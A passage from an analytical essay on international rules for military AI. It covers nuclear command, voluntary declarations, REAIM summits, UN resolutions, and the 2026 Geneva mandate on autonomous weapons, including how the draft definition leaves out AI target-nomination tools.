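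Nuclear powers have not been willing to accept rules from others, despite their shared interests. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and communications, and the United States and Russia voted against it. They may prefer to manage these risks privately with their rivals, or they may want to avoid limiting their own choices.

### Voluntary principles for military AI

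The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states' commitments include testing their systems, keeping them within a responsible chain of command and training users to guard against automation bias. The original text also contained a commitment to human involvement in nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped it from the revised version that other states joined in November 2023. The Arms Control Association says the declaration recommends a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, which is true only of the original text.

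The declaration came out at the first of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that restored the language on nuclear weapons. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China were among those that didn't.

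The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024, which only Russia and North Korea opposed. It affirmed that international law applies to AI throughout its life cycle and asked governments for their views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. The resolution does not bind states.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

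The talks most likely to produce binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. On 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding.

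The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. Austria, Mexico, Brazil and four other countries led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), so the conference settled on "elaborate".

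The same two powers, Russia and the United States, were already among the states that insisted on changes weakening the experts' report in September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Several of those properties would help investigators find out why a strike went wrong.

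Incentives only partly explain the slow progress on targeting rules. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control is easier when few countries have to agree, the rule is simple, and each side can check that the other complies. Two presidents can quickly agree on one sentence about nuclear launch, but rules on autonomous weapons need the consent of 128 governments, cover many kinds of machine and depend on software that inspectors can't easily examine. Rules on targeting might therefore have lagged behind even if militaries had cared as much about mistaken strikes as about nuclear crises.

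### Which rules cover decision support?

AI decision support falls largely outside the texts that are specific enough to constrain anybody.

| Agreement | Status | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political statement | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Trump–Xi talks, September 2026 | Published political commitments | Not by name |
| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | Oral account | Apparently, but without details |
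| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes, by name |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Voluntary | Yes, including advice on nuclear use |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Non-binding | Yes, by implication |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Not yet decided | No, under the experts' draft definition |

The Lima statement keeps the final decision under human control but does not cover the warnings and assessments that shape it. The Seoul blueprint is stronger on this point because it calls for human control over actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as executing it. That wording would cover a program used to tell a president whether an attack is under way.

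The gap in the Geneva talks comes from the draft definition of an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the government experts' December draft, describes it as a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Lavender and Maven would both fall outside this definition, because a system that picks a target and then waits for an officer to click "approve" does not meet it.

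A military could therefore escape the new rules by adding a person who approves everything. Humanitarian law would still apply to each strike, but the draft's additional safeguards would not, even though many of them would suit decision support well. These include limits on the number of attacks and the area they cover, steps to reduce automation bias, screens that users can understand, and internal investigations when something goes wrong. Negotiators could extend most of them to target nomination with little rewriting, but the United States and other users of such software would have to agree.

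### Security arguments and ethical ones

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly argued from law and ethics. They say machines can't reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that letting an algorithm decide to kill a person violates human dignity. The German arms control researchers Niklas Schörnig and Christian Alwardt think campaigners have put too much emphasis on these arguments. They concede that the arguments helped win over many governments, but say they did not impress the countries with the most advanced militaries, which care mainly about keeping their advantage.

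They would put security arguments before legal ones. An arms race in automation, or a war that escalates faster than leaders can follow, threatens every state, however it interprets the law. The legal objection might also disappear if machines became good enough to comply with the law, but the danger of excessive speed would remain. They note that speed is a problem of military networks as a whole, so the Geneva talks' focus on lethal autonomous weapons has kept negotiators from discussing it properly.

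Schörnig and Alwardt want arms control to slow war down. States could limit the speed of certain operations, much as a nuclear power can store warheads apart from missiles to prevent a hasty launch. They could also agree not to act on untested recommendations that come only from a computer. The slower pace would give humans more control. To check compliance, inspectors might open a sealed recorder in each uncrewed weapon when they doubted that a human was in control. Schörnig and Alwardt admit that nobody has worked out how to verify software, and that states might have to accept restrictions where campaigners want a ban.

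Later events fit their diagnosis. Support for binding rules has grown, but the United States and Russia have not changed their positions, and the reference to ethics was among the material removed from the experts' report in September. This doesn't show that security arguments would have worked better, however. A government that expects to win an automation race may welcome speed, and it has already heard warnings about arms races.

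Humanitarian groups have kept their focus on ethics. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026), written for a women's peace organisation, stresses the need for strong rules to uphold human control, ethical standards and the protection of civilians. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict others to targeting objects that are military by nature. *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), a statement to the UN Security Council three days after the Geneva decision, insisted that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

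Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. This gives some support to a flat ban on machines that hunt people over a list of approved situations, which is one of the options Schörnig and Alwardt suggest. The finding is less useful for decision support, since nobody proposes to ban all software that analyses intelligence.

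Campaigners can also point out that a treaty may change behaviour even if the great powers don't join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the trade in them shrank and American forces largely stopped using them. The ban has been weaker where states feel threatened. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Their decision supports Schörnig and Alwardt's view that humanitarian rules need to address states' security fears.

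The best argument against putting security first is that security arguments rely on a government's fear that its own mistakes will harm it. They can persuade nuclear rivals to slow down, and perhaps also two well-armed states in a conventional war. They give a powerful air force no reason to take an extra half-hour to check a house in a territory that can't strike back. The protection of the people in that house depends on the weight w that the attacker gives to their lives, which humanitarian law and the ethical arguments behind it are meant to raise.
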